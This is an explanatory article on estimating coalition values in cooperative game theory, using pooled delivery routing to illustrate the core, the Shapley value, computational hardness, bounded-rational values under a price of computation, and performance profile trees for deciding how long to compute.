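# Estimating the value of a coalition when exact computation is too costly or the outcome is uncertain

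## What a coalition is worth and why that is hard to compute

Delivery companies that serve the same region can often cut their costs by pooling trucks and orders, since one company's van may already pass another's customers. In cooperative game theory, the mathematics of such arrangements, a *coalition* is a group of agents that pool their tasks and resources and act on a joint plan. The agents can be firms, people, robots or programs that negotiate for others. A coalition's *value* is the amount it can earn or save. Prospective members want to know this amount early because it helps them decide whether to cooperate, with whom, and on what terms. Often they have to act on an estimate, because the exact calculation may take too long or the earnings may depend on facts that nobody has yet.

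*Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing* (Mak, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that British heavy goods vehicles use 61% of their weight capacity and drive 30% of their distance empty. Earlier work cited in the paper estimates that companies could save about 4–46% of costs by pooling deliveries. Few companies do this, and Mak and colleagues say a key barrier is the computation needed to divide the savings fairly.

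### A game with three companies

Mak and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Three companies have nine deliveries between them, and each delivery brings in revenue of 1. If they plan separately, their routes cost 3.35 in total. The best plan for all three together costs 2.47, a saving of 0.88. Smaller groups save less:

| Coalition S | Saving v(S) |
| --- | --- |
| Any company alone | 0 |
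| Companies 1 and 2 | 0.76 |
| Companies 1 and 3 | 0.24 |
| Companies 2 and 3 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.88 |

The table is a *characteristic function*, a rule v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S. Each number here is an *exact value*: what the coalition would earn with the best possible joint plan, ignoring the cost of finding that plan. Some theories subtract that cost, which gives a different number. An *estimated value* is any approximation used in place of the exact value.

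Giving each coalition a single value assumes that the value doesn't depend on what outsiders do. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, point out that this assumption holds well enough in many real settings but fails when coalitions compete for a shared resource. For example, if two groups of trucks queue at the same depot, what one group earns depends on what the other does.

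A *coalition structure* is a division of all the agents into non-overlapping coalitions. Three agents can form seven coalitions but only five structures: everyone alone, everyone together, and three ways of joining two and leaving the third out. A structure is worth the sum of its coalitions' values. The best one here is the *grand coalition* of all three companies because the game is *superadditive*, meaning that merging two separate coalitions never lowers their total value. Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings observe in *Computational Coalition Formation* that agents in a superadditive game have no compelling reason to split up.

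Sandholm and colleagues disagree with the older argument that nearly all games are superadditive because a merged group can always go on doing what its parts did before. Merging can bring communication costs or antitrust penalties, and the merged group faces a larger planning problem, which it may not have time to solve.

The companies still have to divide the 0.88. Equal shares would give each of them 0.29. Companies 1 and 2 would then receive 0.59 together, but they could save 0.76 without company 3, so they would do better to leave. The *core* is the set of divisions under which no group could earn more by leaving, so it excludes equal shares. Since companies 1 and 2 must get at least 0.76 together, company 3 can get at most 0.12 in any core division.

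The core usually permits many divisions, and sometimes none. The *Shapley value* always picks exactly one. It is a payment rule that gives each agent its average marginal contribution over all orders of joining. For n agents,

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}) - v(P_\pi(i))\bigr],$$

where π runs over the n! possible orders and $P_\pi(i)$ is the set of agents who joined before agent i. Company 3 joins first in two of the six orders and adds nothing. It adds 0.24 when it joins company 1, 0.01 when it joins company 2, and 0.12 in each of the two orders in which it comes last. The average is 0.08. The same sum gives company 1 about 0.46 and company 2 about 0.34, and this division happens to lie in the core, which is not true of every game. The rule's appeal is that no other has all four of the properties that Elkind and colleagues list: it pays out the whole value,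 gives nothing to an agent who never adds anything, treats interchangeable agents alike, and adds up correctly when the same agents play two games.

The payments can be large relative to the savings. Under the joint plan, company 1 makes only one delivery, and the profit from its own route falls from 1.58 to 0.88. It agrees because the others pay it about 1.16, which covers the loss and its Shapley share.

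### Why the groups, the plans and the payments hang together

Sandholm and colleagues divide coalition formation into three activities: choosing the groups, solving each group's joint planning problem, and dividing the proceeds. These are hard to complete one at a time, because an agent's choice of group depends on what it would be paid there, and what it can demand depends on what it could earn elsewhere.

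In the delivery example, the value of companies 1 and 2 as a pair limits company 3's share. That pair never forms a coalition on its own, but someone still has to solve its routing problem to find the limit. Suppose the software found only a poor joint route for the pair and recorded a saving of 0.50. Equal shares would then look stable, and company 3 might receive 0.29, more than twice the most it could receive under the true figures.

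In some games, even a small drop in the grand coalition's value would empty the core. *Cooperative games and multiagent systems* (Airiau, 2013) repeats a three-agent example in which the pairs are worth 90, 80 and 70 and the grand coalition is worth 120. The only division in the core is 50, 40 and 30. If the grand coalition were worth 119, the core would be empty, because some pair could get more by leaving, however the 119 was divided.

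Choosing the wrong groups also rules out a stable division of the payoff. Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues note in *Coalition Structure Generation* that a division can be in the core only if the agents have formed a coalition structure with the highest total value. Agents who want a stable agreement therefore need to know the coalitions' values even if none of them cares about the total.

### Solving one coalition's planning problem

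A computer can immediately find the best joint plan for nine deliveries, but planning for real fleets is much harder. In 1997, Sandholm and Lesser published a theory of coalitions among agents with limited computing power and tested it on vehicle routing problems, using data from five dispatch centers. These problems were too large to solve exactly with the technology of the time.

Vehicle routing is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for solving one would yield polynomial-time methods for all of NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe that none exists. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, is the basis for calling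 exact routing intractable. That description applies to the worst case, and many individual routing problems are easy to solve.

P ≠ NP would rule out polynomial-time algorithms, but it would not show that a problem needs exponential time. For that stronger claim, researchers long cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, and the result has been formalized in the proof-checking language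 Lean.

So researchers can no longer cite the hypothesis to show that routing, or any other coalition problem, takes exponential time. In practice, hardly anything has changed. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that the statements researchers once derived from the hypothesis may still be true, although the hypothesis no longer supports them. OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which is vehicle routing with a single truck, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The best algorithms for n stops still take roughly $2^n$ steps.

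Even for 3-SAT, the gain is theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. P versus NP was still open a week later, when Fortnow returned to the subject in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

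### The number of coalitions

A group of n agents contains $2^n - 1$ coalitions, since each agent is either in or out and the empty group does not count. If one second sufficed to value a coalition, which is generous for a routing problem of any size, the work would grow as follows:

| Agents | Coalitions | Time at one second each | Coalition structures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 7 seconds | 5 |
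| 10 | 1,023 | 17 minutes | 115,975 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 12 days | about 5 × 10¹³ |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 34 years | about 8 × 10²³ |

A thousand computers would cut the 34 years to about 12 days, but adding ten more agents would raise the time to about 34 years again. The practical limit is much lower in collaborative routing, where Mak and colleagues cite a maximum of six carriers for methods that need the value of every coalition. Six carriers form only 63 coalitions, so the limit is probably due more to the work of solving each routing problem than to the number of problems.

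The last column matters when the game is not superadditive and somebody has to find the best coalition structure. Rahwan and colleagues report that the yes-or-no form of this problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP), even if any coalition's value can be looked up without computing it.

When the values follow no pattern, a procedure must read all of the exponentially many values to guarantee that it finds the best coalition structure. If it skips one, it gives the same answer whether that coalition is worth nothing or a thousand times all the others together, and in one of those cases the answer is wrong. Sandholm and colleagues conclude that leaving out even a single coalition can put the best remaining structure arbitrarily far below the true optimum. The exponential running time does not depend on any unproven conjecture and would remain even if P = NP, because the time is spent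 reading the values.

Most real games have some structure that can greatly reduce the computation. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* gives the example of two carriers that work in different cities. Joining them creates no new savings, so there is no need to solve their joint routing problem. A limit on coalition size also reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate.

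*Complexity of coalition structure generation* (Aziz and de Keijzer, 2011) studies agents who fall into a few types, with agents of the same type interchangeable. A coalition's value then depends only on how many members it has of each type. If thirty agents fall into two known types of fifteen, there are 255 distinct kinds of coalition to value instead of about a billion coalitions. At one second per valuation, this takes about four minutes.

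However, the types have to be known. Aziz and de Keijzer also constructed games with two types in which every coalition of fewer than half the agents is worth 0 and every coalition of more than half is worth 1. One secret coalition of exactly half the agents is worth 1, and all others of that size are worth 0. Its members are one type and the remaining agents are the other, so identifying the types requires finding that coalition, which is one of 155 million candidates when there are thirty agents. They proved that any method, including a randomised one, needs on the order of $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ look-ups to discover the types.

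The delivery companies are an in-between case. Their coalition values all follow from one set of addresses, trucks and orders, so the argument about unread numbers does not strictly apply to them. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could in principle find the best coalition structure from that data without listing the coalitions. As things stand, the companies have exponentially many coalitions to list and a hard problem to solve for each one.

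### Outcomes that nobody knows yet

A coalition with an excellent plan may still not know what it will earn, because next week's orders have not come in, a truck may break down, or a new partner may turn out to be slow. Airiau lists uncertainty about coalition values and about other agents' competence among the issues that arise when the classical theory is applied to real environments. That theory assumes the characteristic function is common knowledge. Companies may also withhold the data needed to determine a coalition's value, since a partner in deliveries is often a competitor for customers.

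The outcome can be uncertain even when the other two difficulties are absent. Rahwan and colleagues mention virtual power plants as one application, in which separate generators act as one to make their expected output less uncertain. For three wind farms, adding up the output is trivial and there are only seven coalitions to consider, but nobody knows tomorrow's wind. More computing time can improve a route plan, but it can't replace missing information, which the agents have to get from observations, forecasts or experience with one another. They also have to choose a single number to represent a range of possible earnings, which they wouldn't need to do if the value were only slow to calculate.

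### A coalition's value and an agent's share of it

Estimating v(S) and estimating what one member of S should receive are separate tasks. Finding v(S) means solving one planning problem for the whole group. An agent's Shapley value depends on the difference the agent makes to every possible group of the other agents, including the empty group. With 20 agents, that means computing 524,288 differences, even if each v(S) can be looked up immediately. Sampling methods instead average the agent's differences over randomly selected joining orders, though they still need a value for each coalition that comes up in those orders.

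One can approximate the share directly. *Fair Sharing* (2019) considers passengers who split the cost of a shared ride, and proves that no polynomial-time algorithm computes their Shapley values in the general problem unless P = NP. In a variant where the passengers have an order of priority, the computation takes only polynomial time, and the paper recommends the resulting payments as an excellent *proxy*, an easily computed formula used in place of a quantity that is hard to compute. The proxy stands in for the passengers' payments and does not estimate v(S) for any particular group.

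Mak and colleagues did without the characteristic function. They trained software agents, by trial and error over many simulated cases, to bargain over partners and payments using only the delivery data. The agreements correlated well with the Shapley value, and run time fell by 88% because the routing problem had to be solved only for the coalition that formed. The experiments had three carriers, so it is unclear how well the agents would bargain in larger groups, where the time saved would matter most.

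Checking stability is a third task, and its difficulty can depend on whether the value of one particular coalition is known. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a superadditive game by listing only the coalitions that create some new gain. Any other coalition is worth the highest total it can reach by splitting into listed ones. With that description, deciding whether the core contains any division is NP-complete. If the value of the grand coalition is also given, the question is easy to answer with a linear program that checks whether payments can total no more than that value and still give every listed coalition at least what it could earn alone.

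## Coalition value when computation has a price

For a carrier that can't compute the best possible routes, another hour of computing is worth buying only if it cuts the cost of the routes by more than the hour costs. Sandholm (1993), who built a system in which dispatch centers traded deliveries, remarked that working out what a trade is worth takes time and that game theory had ignored this. Sandholm and Lesser's *Coalition Formation Among Bounded Rational Agents* (1995) put a price on computation and subtracted that cost from what a coalition earns. The full version of the theory appeared in their *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents* (1997).

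The term *bounded rationality* comes from research on people, whose limited ability to reason keeps them from acting as economic theory predicts. Sandholm and Lesser use it for agents with limited computing power. Their theory is normative, meaning it concerns what such agents should do given the cost of computation.

### The value after paying for computation

Suppose a coalition plans its routes with an *anytime algorithm*, which returns a usable solution whenever it is stopped and finds better ones if it runs longer. The algorithm's *performance profile* records the expected solution quality after each amount of computation.

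Let $c_S(r)$ be the cost of coalition S's routes after r units of computation, and let p be the price of a unit. If the coalition stops after r units, it pays $c_S(r) + pr$ in total. Its *bounded-rational value* is the best it can earn once it has paid for its own computation:

$$v_S(p) = -\min_r\,[\,c_S(r) + p\,r\,].$$

Sandholm and colleagues describe this as the coalition's value when it best trades off the quality of its solution against the cost of computing it. The minus sign turns a cost into a value. The formula leaves out delivery revenue, which is the same whichever routes the trucks take. The values in this section are therefore negative, and a value closer to zero is better.

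When p = 0, the coalition computes until its algorithm stops finding improvements. If the algorithm eventually finds the best routes, $v_S(0)$ is the exact value. Many practical routing methods stop improving before they find the best routes, in which case $v_S(0)$ is below the exact value even though computing is free.

If a coalition stopped after r units whatever the price, its value would be $-c_S(r) - pr$, a straight line in p with slope −r. Since the coalition can choose r, its value $v_S$ at each price is the highest of these lines. None of the lines rises with p, so $v_S$ can't rise either.

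The highest of several straight lines is also convex, which means that the graph never goes above the straight segment joining two of its points. To check this, take two prices p and p′ and a price q between them, with $q = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)p'$. Let r be the amount of computation that the coalition chooses at price q. Then

$$v_S(q) = \lambda[-c_S(r) - pr] + (1-\lambda)[-c_S(r) - p'r] \le \lambda v_S(p) + (1-\lambda)v_S(p'),$$

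because r may not be the best choice at p or at p′.

The slope of $v_S$ at price p is −r, where r is now the amount of computation the coalition chooses at that price. If the coalition uses ten units and the price rises by a cent, its value falls by ten cents, as long as the increase is too small to make another amount better. At some prices two amounts are equally good, and the graph has a corner there. As the price rises past a corner, the coalition switches to the smaller amount, so a price increase never leads it to buy more computation.

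These facts give a quick bound on the value at other prices. If a carrier would use two units at a price of 0 and pay 50 for its routes, its total cost at price p is at most 50 + 2p, because it could always buy the same two units.

### When two carriers should merge

In this fictional example, two identical carriers can each find routes that cost 52 after one unit of computation and 50 after two. If they merge, they plan all the deliveries together, and the routes cost 110 after one unit, 96 after four and 90 after ten. Nobody has a usable plan before the first unit, and costs stay the same between the listed amounts of computation.

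| Price of a unit | Units used separately | Total cost separately | Units used together | Total cost together | Gain from merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 10 or 4 | 100 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 or 2 | 108 | 4 | 104 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 110 | 4 | 108 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 112 | 4 | 112 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 114 | 1 | 115 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | 116 | 1 | 116 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 120 | 1 | 118 | 2 |

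The gain from merging is $v_{12}(p) - v_1(p) - v_2(p)$. Since the slope of each value is minus the amount of computation used, the slope of the gain is the number of units of computation the carriers use separately minus the number they use together.

The gain from merging is 10 when computation is free. The merged pair then uses ten units and the separate carriers use four between them, so the gain falls by 6 for each increase of 1 in the price per unit. At a price of 1, the pair stops buying its last six units because they reduce the cost of its routes by only 6. Both arrangements then use four units, so the gain stays at 4 as the price rises from 1 to 2.

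At a price of 2, each separate carrier gives up its second unit, which was saving it 2. The separate carriers now use two units in total and the pair still uses four, so the gain from merging falls again and reaches zero at a price of 4. Above 4, merging loses money, and it loses the most at a price of about 4.67, where the pair gives up three more units that together had been saving it 14.

From there on, the pair uses one unit of computation and the separate carriers use two, so a price increase adds twice as much to the separate carriers' costs. The joint routes cost 110, which is 6 more than the two sets of separate routes, so merging breaks even at a price of 6 and saves money at any higher price. The reason for merging is then entirely different from what it was at the start, because the carriers now gain by paying for one run of the planner instead of two.

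As the price of computation rises, each coalition's value can only fall, but the gain is a difference between convex functions and can fall and then rise again. A price increase can therefore break up a coalition, and a further increase can cause it to form again.

The merger becomes worthwhile again at prices above 6 because the example requires everyone to buy at least one unit of computation. If the carriers could reuse last week's routes for free, nobody would compute once the price was high enough, and the gain from merging would no longer depend on the price.

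### Superadditivity and the core at a given price

Once p is fixed, $v_S(p)$ is a characteristic function like any other, and the standard definitions carry over. A game is *bounded-rational superadditive* at price p if

$$v_{S\cup T}(p) \ge v_S(p) + v_T(p)$$

for every two coalitions S and T with no members in common. A division of the payoff is in the *bounded-rational core* at price p if the payments add up to what the agents' coalition structure earns after paying for computation, and if every coalition S receives at least $v_S(p)$. No group can then do better by leaving, when it has to pay for the planning it would do on its own.

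A game can be superadditive in the ordinary sense without being bounded-rational superadditive. Suppose the best possible routes in the example cost 50 for each carrier alone and 90 for the pair. The exact values are then −50 and −90, and the pair's value is better than the carriers' separate total of −100. At a computation price of 5, the values are −57 for each carrier and −115 for the pair, which is worse than the separate total of −114.

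A merger can also be profitable only when computation has a price. If the merger brought legal costs of 12, it would lose 2 with free computation, so the ordinary property would fail. At any computation price above 18, it would be profitable because the saving on the second planning run would cover both the legal costs and the worse routes.

Two agents always have some stable arrangement, since they can stay apart. With three agents, the price of computation can remove every stable division, even when all three would gain by working together. The example can be extended with a third identical carrier. Any two of the three have the profile given above for a pair, and all three together can find routes that cost 141 after eight units and 130 after twenty.

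If computation is free, the three carriers save 20 compared with working alone, and any two could save 10 without the third. Dividing the 20 equally gives every pair 13.3, so no pair would gain by leaving. At a price of 2, a carrier alone pays 54 in total, a pair pays 104, and all three together pay 157. The three now save 5, while a pair saves 4. Working together is still the best structure, and the game is still bounded-rational superadditive.

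Yet its bounded-rational core is empty. Each of the three pairs will leave unless it receives at least 4 of the savings. These requirements add up to 12 and count every carrier twice, so the carriers would need to save at least 6 in total. They save 5, and any other structure saves less. The core becomes empty once the price passes 1.5. At that price the three save exactly 6, and a higher price reduces the saving because they use more computation together than they would separately.

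Methods for finding a core division need no change either. Sandholm and colleagues describe one that alternates between two steps. When a coalition could earn more than its members currently receive, the method divides the difference equally among those members. It then lowers every agent's payment by the same amount, just enough to make the total affordable again. The payments converge to a core division if one exists. The three carriers could use this method with the values for a price of 1, but at a price of 2 no core division exists.

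The definition of the core charges the cost of computation to the coalition as a whole. If the members can pay one another, it doesn't matter whose computer does the work, since they divide what is left after that cost. Without such payments, one would have to know each member's share of the computation. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) considers a related case, in which a single program controls all the members of a coalition. It assigns a complexity to running the coalition, but notes that it is unclear how to define the complexity of an individual player under that program's control.

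### Keeping the separate plans

The loss between prices of 4 and 6 looks avoidable. At a price of 5, the merged carriers could run their two old planners for one unit each, keep the separate routes, and pay 114 instead of 115. This is the classical argument for superadditivity, and it works just as well when computation costs money. If a merged coalition can use its members' planners, then for any r and s it can have a plan that costs $c_S(r) + c_T(s)$ and uses r + s units. Therefore

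$$v_{S\cup T}(p) \ge -\min_{r,s}\,[\,c_S(r) + c_T(s) + p(r+s)\,] = v_S(p) + v_T(p).$$

If merging itself is free, every game is bounded-rational superadditive at every price. In the example, the gain between 4 and 6 would be zero instead of negative, and the rest of the table would not change.

Sandholm and colleagues reply that a merged group faces a harder planning problem. That is true in the example, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the merged carriers don't have to solve the joint problem. They know the performance profiles, so they can tell before buying any computation that joint planning isn't worthwhile at a price of 5.

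One can defend the reply by defining a coalition as a group that acts on a joint plan. Two carriers that keep their own routes haven't pooled anything, and signing a merger agreement would not change what their trucks do. The disagreement is then largely about words, since both sides would tell the carriers to plan separately at a price of 5. But it affects how to read a finding that some game is not bounded-rational superadditive, because the finding may only mean that one particular algorithm does badly on the pooled problem.

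A better algorithm could use the separate routes as its starting point. Sandholm's 1993 system did something similar without a merger. He tested it on a week of real data from five dispatch centers around Finland that belonged to two companies. Each center first planned its own routes with a quick heuristic. The centers then offered deliveries to one another, and a center took over a delivery if it could make it for less than the offering center expected to save by giving it up.

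The trades led to considerable savings, although not every trade helped. Bids were binding, and a center's routes could change between its bid and the award, so centers with several open bids sometimes had to take on deliveries that raised their costs. When Sandholm allowed each center only one announcement and one bid at a time, every center's costs fell steadily.

In the two-carrier example, a joint planner of this kind would have routes costing 104 after two units and could only improve on them. The profile with 110 after one unit and 96 after four is for a planner that starts from scratch. Whether the merger is profitable at a price of 5 therefore depends on the software as well as the customers' addresses.

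Other costs of merging are harder to avoid. If the carriers must spend $k$ on communication or lawyers to merge, the merged coalition gets only $v_S(p) + v_T(p) - k$ by keeping the old plans, and superadditivity can fail for that reason alone.

When computing time is short, the plan an agent can fall back on also depends on how it spends that time. Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, study two agents who must stop computing at a deadline and then bargain over whether to pool their problems. An agent that works on the joint problem has less time for its own, so it has a worse plan to fall back on if the bargaining fails.

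Uncertainty about the algorithm has a similar effect even without a deadline. Suppose the two carriers buy four units at 3 each, expecting joint routes that cost 96, but get routes that cost 115. If they then buy two more units to plan separately, they will have paid 122 in total, compared with 110 if they had planned separately from the start. The reply to the classical argument is much stronger here than in a model where everyone knows the profiles.

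### The experiment with five dispatch centers

The five dispatch centers in Sandholm and Lesser's routing experiment could form only 31 coalitions and 52 coalition structures. Sandholm and colleagues explain that there were few enough structures to check every one. Routing was the hard part, so a coalition's value had to depend on how well its algorithm could solve the routing problem and on the price of computation.

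The experiment included games among three, four and all five of the centers. Each came in two versions, one with a limit on the length of a truck's route and one without. Such a limit can matter to a coalition because it rules out plans in which one center's truck makes a long detour to reach another center's customers.

In the game among all five centers, however, the best structure was the same in both versions, with Centers 2 and 5 working together and the other three working alone. In some smaller games, the best structure changed with the price of computation. Centers 1, 2 and 3, for instance, did best as a single coalition at some prices and separately at others.

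The grand coalition of five centers must have lost because of the planning, since with perfect planning and no cost to merging, the five centers can do at least as well together as in any other structure. Pooling may have offered gains that the algorithm failed to find at an acceptable price, or it may have offered so little that even slightly worse planning made the larger coalition unattractive. The exact values would be needed to tell which happened.

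The experiment supports the main claim of the 1997 article, that the best coalition structure depends heavily on the performance profiles and the price of computation. It used real deliveries, so the effect isn't confined to constructed examples. But one data set is too little to tell how often computation changes the best structure or how much money is at stake. Today's faster computers and better routing software would also give different profiles, and possibly different coalitions.

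### Known performance and unlimited computation

Larson and Sandholm point out three restrictions of the 1997 theory. It assumes that agents know in advance exactly how well their algorithms will perform, and that they can buy as much computation as they like. It also covers only outcomes, so it can identify a stable structure but doesn't describe how the agents would negotiate or what each would choose to compute along the way.

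Assuming known performance makes the theory much easier to apply, because an agent can calculate $v_S(p)$ from the profile without planning any routes. Sandholm and colleagues explain that the agents can therefore choose a coalition structure first, and only the coalitions in that structure need to solve their planning problems. In the five-center case, the agents compare 31 calculated values and then run the planner four times, once for centers 2 and 5 together and once for each of the others.

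Sandholm and colleagues' method of searching for the best coalition structure requires values that are not negative, but values that count only costs are all negative. They suggest subtracting the lowest coalition value from every coalition's value, and say that this leaves the game strategically equivalent. However, it can change which structure is best, because the adjustment applies to each coalition, so structures with more coalitions gain more.

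This goes wrong for the two carriers. With free computation, each is worth −50 alone and the pair is worth −90, so they should merge. Subtracting −90 from each value gives 40 for each carrier and 0 for the pair, so staying separate now seems better by 80. It is safe to add a fixed amount for each agent instead. Adding 50 per carrier gives 0 for each carrier alone and 10 for the pair, which is the saving from merging.

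In practice, a profile would have to come from earlier runs on similar problems, and the average over earlier weeks doesn't determine how well the planner will do on tonight's deliveries. If the result is worse than expected, an agent may want to change coalitions after the computation has begun. Sandholm and colleagues conclude that agents can no longer separate choosing a coalition structure from planning when performance is uncertain.

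The theory also has each coalition pay only for computing its own plan. If the agents had no profiles and had to run the planner to value each coalition, someone would have to pay for valuing coalitions that never form. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) notes that a self-interested agent has no incentive to accurately value a coalition it will never join.

Later authors have also used the bounded-rational value more loosely. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) cites Sandholm and Lesser for the idea that a coalition's value may be the best outcome it can achieve with limited computational resources. But a limit on computation can lead to a result that no price per unit would produce. Suppose the merged pair in the example could also use eight units of computation to find routes that cost 94. It would not stop there at any price, because it would do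 better to continue to ten units if the price were below 2, and to stop at four if the price were above 0.5. If computation were free but the trucks had to leave after eight units, the pair would use those routes.

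## Deciding how long to compute and on which problem

Two carriers that know exactly how their planner will perform can decide before they start how much computation to buy. If its performance is uncertain, they learn something about the run from each unit they buy and can use it to decide whether to buy another. The next unit is worth its price if the improvement they expect from it, now or later, is large enough, and they can estimate that improvement from records of earlier runs.

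### Building a performance profile tree

Larson and Sandholm organise such records in a *performance profile tree*, in which each past run is a path. Suppose two carriers have run a joint planner in each of the past ten weeks. The planner starts from their separate routes, so the saving is 0 at first, and it can use at most three units of computation.

| Number of runs | Saving after 1 unit | Saving after 2 units | Saving after 3 units |
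| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The carriers begin the tree with a single node for a saving of 0. The first run, with savings of 4, 10 and 14, adds a chain of three nodes below it. Each later run follows the existing nodes while its savings match them and adds new nodes once they differ. The carriers then divide the number of runs that passed through each node by the number that passed through the node above, which gives the probability of that step. Half of the runs saved 4 after one unit, so that branch has a probability of 0.5. Four of the five runs that went from 4 to 10 continued to 14, so that step has a probability of 0.8.

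The tree has two nodes for a saving of 10 after two units because the runs reached it in different ways. If this week's run went from 4 to 10, the expected saving after another unit is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 10 = 13.2. The expected gain of 3.2 is more than the unit's price of 2, so the unit is worth buying. If the run reached 10 at once and stayed there, the carriers have no reason, based on the records, to expect a larger saving, and they should stop.

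Let q(n) be the saving at node n, p the price of a unit, and P(n′ | n) the probability of moving from n to n′. The most the carriers can expect from node n onwards is

$$V(n) = \max\Bigl\{\,q(n),\; -p + \sum_{n'} P(n'\mid n)\,V(n')\Bigr\}.$$

The first term is what they get by stopping, and the second is what they expect from buying another unit. Money they have already spent is left out because they can't get it back. Only the first term applies at the end of each path, so they work backwards from there. At a price of 2, the value is 11.2 after the path from 4 to 10, 9.2 after a first saving of 4, and 10 after a first saving of 10. At the start it is 0.5 × 9.2 + 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 7.6. This is the pair's expected bounded-rational value, measured as a saving over separate routes.

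The carriers would earn less with simpler records:

| What the carriers look at | What they do at a price of 2 | Expected saving after paying for computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average saving after each unit | Always buy two units | 6 |
| Units used and current saving | Stop when the saving reaches 10 | 7 |
| Whole path of the run | Stop after one unit if the saving is 10, otherwise buy all three | 7.6 |

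Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, compared these three methods on vehicle routing and factory scheduling. Their routing data came from a dispatch center with 15 trucks and 300 deliveries. They built the records from 1,000 runs on random sets of 60 deliveries and tested the records on sets drawn from other deliveries. They scored each method by dividing the lowest total cost possible with hindsight by the method's total cost, so a perfect score is 1.

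The tree's average score was at least 0.93 in routing and 0.99 in scheduling at every computation price tested. The average curve scored as low as 0.68 in routing and 0.95 in scheduling. The method that used only the current solution quality fell to 0.13 in routing and 0.07 in scheduling at medium prices. That method stops too early in the carriers' example, but in the experiments it often kept computing after a run had stopped improving. Adding other information to the tree, such as how unevenly the planner had spread the deliveries among the trucks, raised the routing score by at most 0.03.

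With 551 levels of solution quality and 1,943 time steps, the routing tree could in principle have been enormous, but it had fewer than two million edges because it only needed to store paths that some run had taken. Lack of data is a more serious obstacle for coalitions. Two companies that have never worked together have no joint runs to learn from, and the 2004 tests don't show how well records from one company predict a planner's performance on another's deliveries.

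### Looking more than one step ahead

In the carriers' example, a rule that looked only one unit ahead would lead to the same choices as the full calculation. Suppose instead that a planner spends the first unit working out driving times, which saves nothing, and then uses them in the second unit to save 6. Each unit costs 2. A planner following the one-step rule would compare a gain of 0 with a cost of 2 and stop. Buying both units would leave the carriers 2 better off, since they would save 6 after paying 4.

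*Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this mistake by defining the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computation involved. The first unit is therefore worth 2, even though it saves nothing by itself.

If the probabilities are right, a one-step rule may stop too early but never continues too long, because whenever computing for one more unit and then stopping is better than stopping now, the best plan also continues. *Selecting Computations* (2014) proves that the rule is right to stop if it would also stop in every state that further computation could lead to. This condition would hold for a planner whose expected improvements only ever shrink, but it fails in the driving-time example, because after the first unit the rule would continue to the second.

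The same paper applies the result to a choice between an option with a known payoff λ, between 0 and 1, and an option with a payoff of 1 with an unknown probability. The agent can simulate the second option repeatedly, and each simulation subtracts c from its payoff. After n simulations, another one can shift the agent's estimate only slightly, and its expected benefit is at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). Once this bound falls below c, it stays below c as n grows, so the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations. When c is 0.01, the limit is 22.

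### Pricing a few deliveries at a time

Carriers can also cooperate without planning all their deliveries together. In Sandholm's 1993 system, a dispatch center bidding for another center's deliveries needed to know their *marginal cost*, the amount they would add to the cost of its routes. If f(A) is the cost of the best routes for a set A of deliveries, the marginal cost of taking on another set T is f(A ∪ T) − f(A).

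Computing the exact marginal cost would require solving two hard routing problems. The centers inserted the new deliveries into their current routes and left everything else unchanged. This is fast, but the estimate depends on how good those routes are. Suppose a center's best routes would cost 100 without the new deliveries and 112 with them, but its current routes cost 108 and inserting the deliveries raises that to 115. It estimates a marginal cost of 7 and bids 8. It gains 1 if it drives those routes, but if it later finds the best ones, it will have accepted 8 for work that costs it 12. Sandholm required a center to leave the negotiations before replanning its routes, because replanning would invalidate its estimates.

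A center with unsettled bids also didn't know which deliveries it would end up with. Five unsettled bids have 32 possible outcomes, and the marginal cost of the next set of deliveries can differ in each. A safe bid covers the highest of these costs, and an opportunistic one covers only the lowest. In the tests, the centers assumed that they would win none of their unsettled bids, which is usually close to the truth when many centers compete.

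The centers also had to choose which sets of deliveries to price. If two parcels are going to the same remote village, giving away only one saves almost nothing because a truck still has to go there, but giving away both saves the whole trip. A center that prices deliveries one at a time misses this trade, so the more refined versions of the system grouped deliveries that were close together on a route.

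Even with quick estimates, some centers received offers faster than they could price them. Sandholm had them ignore offers older than a time limit. This cleared the backlog, but it was a crude way to ration computation, since an offer's age is a poor indicator of how much it could save.

### Computing before a negotiation

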